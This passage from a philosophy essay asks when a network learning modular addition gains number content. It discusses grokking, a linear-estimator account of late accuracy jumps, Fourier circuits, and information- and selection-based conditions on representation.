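A complete lookup table would also pass this test, so passing it shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but not that a single mechanism makes them consistent. If number content required only this consistency, it would begin around the jump in held-out accuracy rather than when the circuit starts to form.

Training one network on several tasks would be a better test of the reply. Suppose researchers trained it to add, subtract and count the dots in pictures, using the same vector for 40 in every task. It might learn to count the dots in new pictures while it was still memorizing its sums. Its memorized sums would then involve states that already had a wider use, much as the woman's do, and the reply would imply that those sums are about numbers.

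Large language models are already closer to this case. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Such a model also uses numbers in many other tasks, so even a sum it merely recalled could be about numbers.

The comparison with people therefore seems to show that a system can have number content without a general rule for addition. It does not show that the small network has such content while it memorizes, because the network has no other task from which its number vectors could have acquired it. A structural theorist can accept both points by treating the Fourier circuit as one way to connect states systematically to numbers, and the only way available to this network.

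### A late jump with no new mechanism

A model's held-out accuracy can jump without any change in how the model works, so the jump alone doesn't show that a network has begun to understand. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Training moves its weights towards those of a "teacher" model of the same kind, which supplies the right answers. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a fixed threshold.

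The test loss depends on the distance between the two models' weights in every direction equally. The training loss gives more importance to directions in which the training examples happen to vary most, and training removes the error fastest in exactly those directions. The training loss is therefore smaller. Let λ be the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. If λ is less than 1 and there is no weight decay, then late in training

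test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)²

In one of Levi and colleagues' experiments, the model had 1,000 weights and λ was 0.9. By the formula, the test loss is then about 380 times the training loss. Both losses shrink at about the same exponential rate, so the test loss falls below the threshold much later than the training loss. Accuracy on new examples rises late and steeply, although the model has computed the same kind of weighted sum since its first step. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in this setting is an artifact of how researchers define accuracy and does not mark a transition from memorization to understanding.

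A late jump in accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of understanding or new content. In modular addition, the jump is sharp partly because accuracy does not reflect the circuit's growing influence until the right answer gets the highest score.

But the linear model does not explain everything that happens when networks learn modular addition. Without weight decay, the linear model's test loss can only fall, whereas in Power and colleagues' best-known run the test loss rose for much of the time before accuracy jumped. A steady approach to the right weights also does not explain why networks that have memorized their training sums can do worse than guessing on new ones.

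For modular addition, two other findings are evidence of a new mechanism, independent of the jump in test accuracy. The kernel that Mohamadi and colleagues tracked changed drastically, and the finished network depends on its key frequencies. A case for understanding should rest on these findings, and so should a structural theorist's case for content.

### What the earlier states were about

Separating understanding from content helps success theorists answer one argument for structural theories, that number content must begin with the circuit because the circuit makes such an important difference. If that difference is that the network comes to understand addition, a success theorist can agree that the circuit matters and still date content earlier.

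The success theorist still needs a positive reason to think that content came before understanding, and accounts of understanding do not give one. Understanding how 40 and 90 add presumably requires states that are about 40 and 90, but those states could have acquired their content long before the understanding or at the same time.

One way to defend the idea that the network represented numbers all along is to appeal to information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses carrying information as one of five conditions on representation drawn from the philosophical literature. On Dretske's definition, as the paper reports it, a state carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Suppose that a pattern of hidden activity occurs only when the inputs are 40 and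 90. Given that pattern, the inputs are certain to add up to 17, because 40 and 90 always do.

This defence makes it far too easy for a network to carry information about sums. An untrained network with a distinct pattern for each pair would already carry it, along with the information that 40 is even and that 90 is not prime. So the defence implies that number content begins at random initialization, before the network has had any success.

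Goldstein and Levinstein also require a representation to come from a process of selection, which training could provide. This condition fits the success theorist's preferred date better, because training has shaped the network's answers by the end of memorization. But we then have to ask what training selected the states for. The networks with false labels showed that "matching the labels" and "giving the sums" are different answers to that question, and saying that the network lacks understanding does not help us choose between them.

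Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the objection that language models do not represent the world because memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain their behavior. They reject this objection, but it concerns representation as well as understanding, so a success theorist cannot assume that memorization is a problem only for understanding.

The idea that the network had content all along is most plausible for its vectors for individual numbers, which exist both before and after the transition. It is much less plausible for the sum, because the finished circuit's state for a sum of 17 did not exist during the memorizing stage and so can't have kept its content from then.
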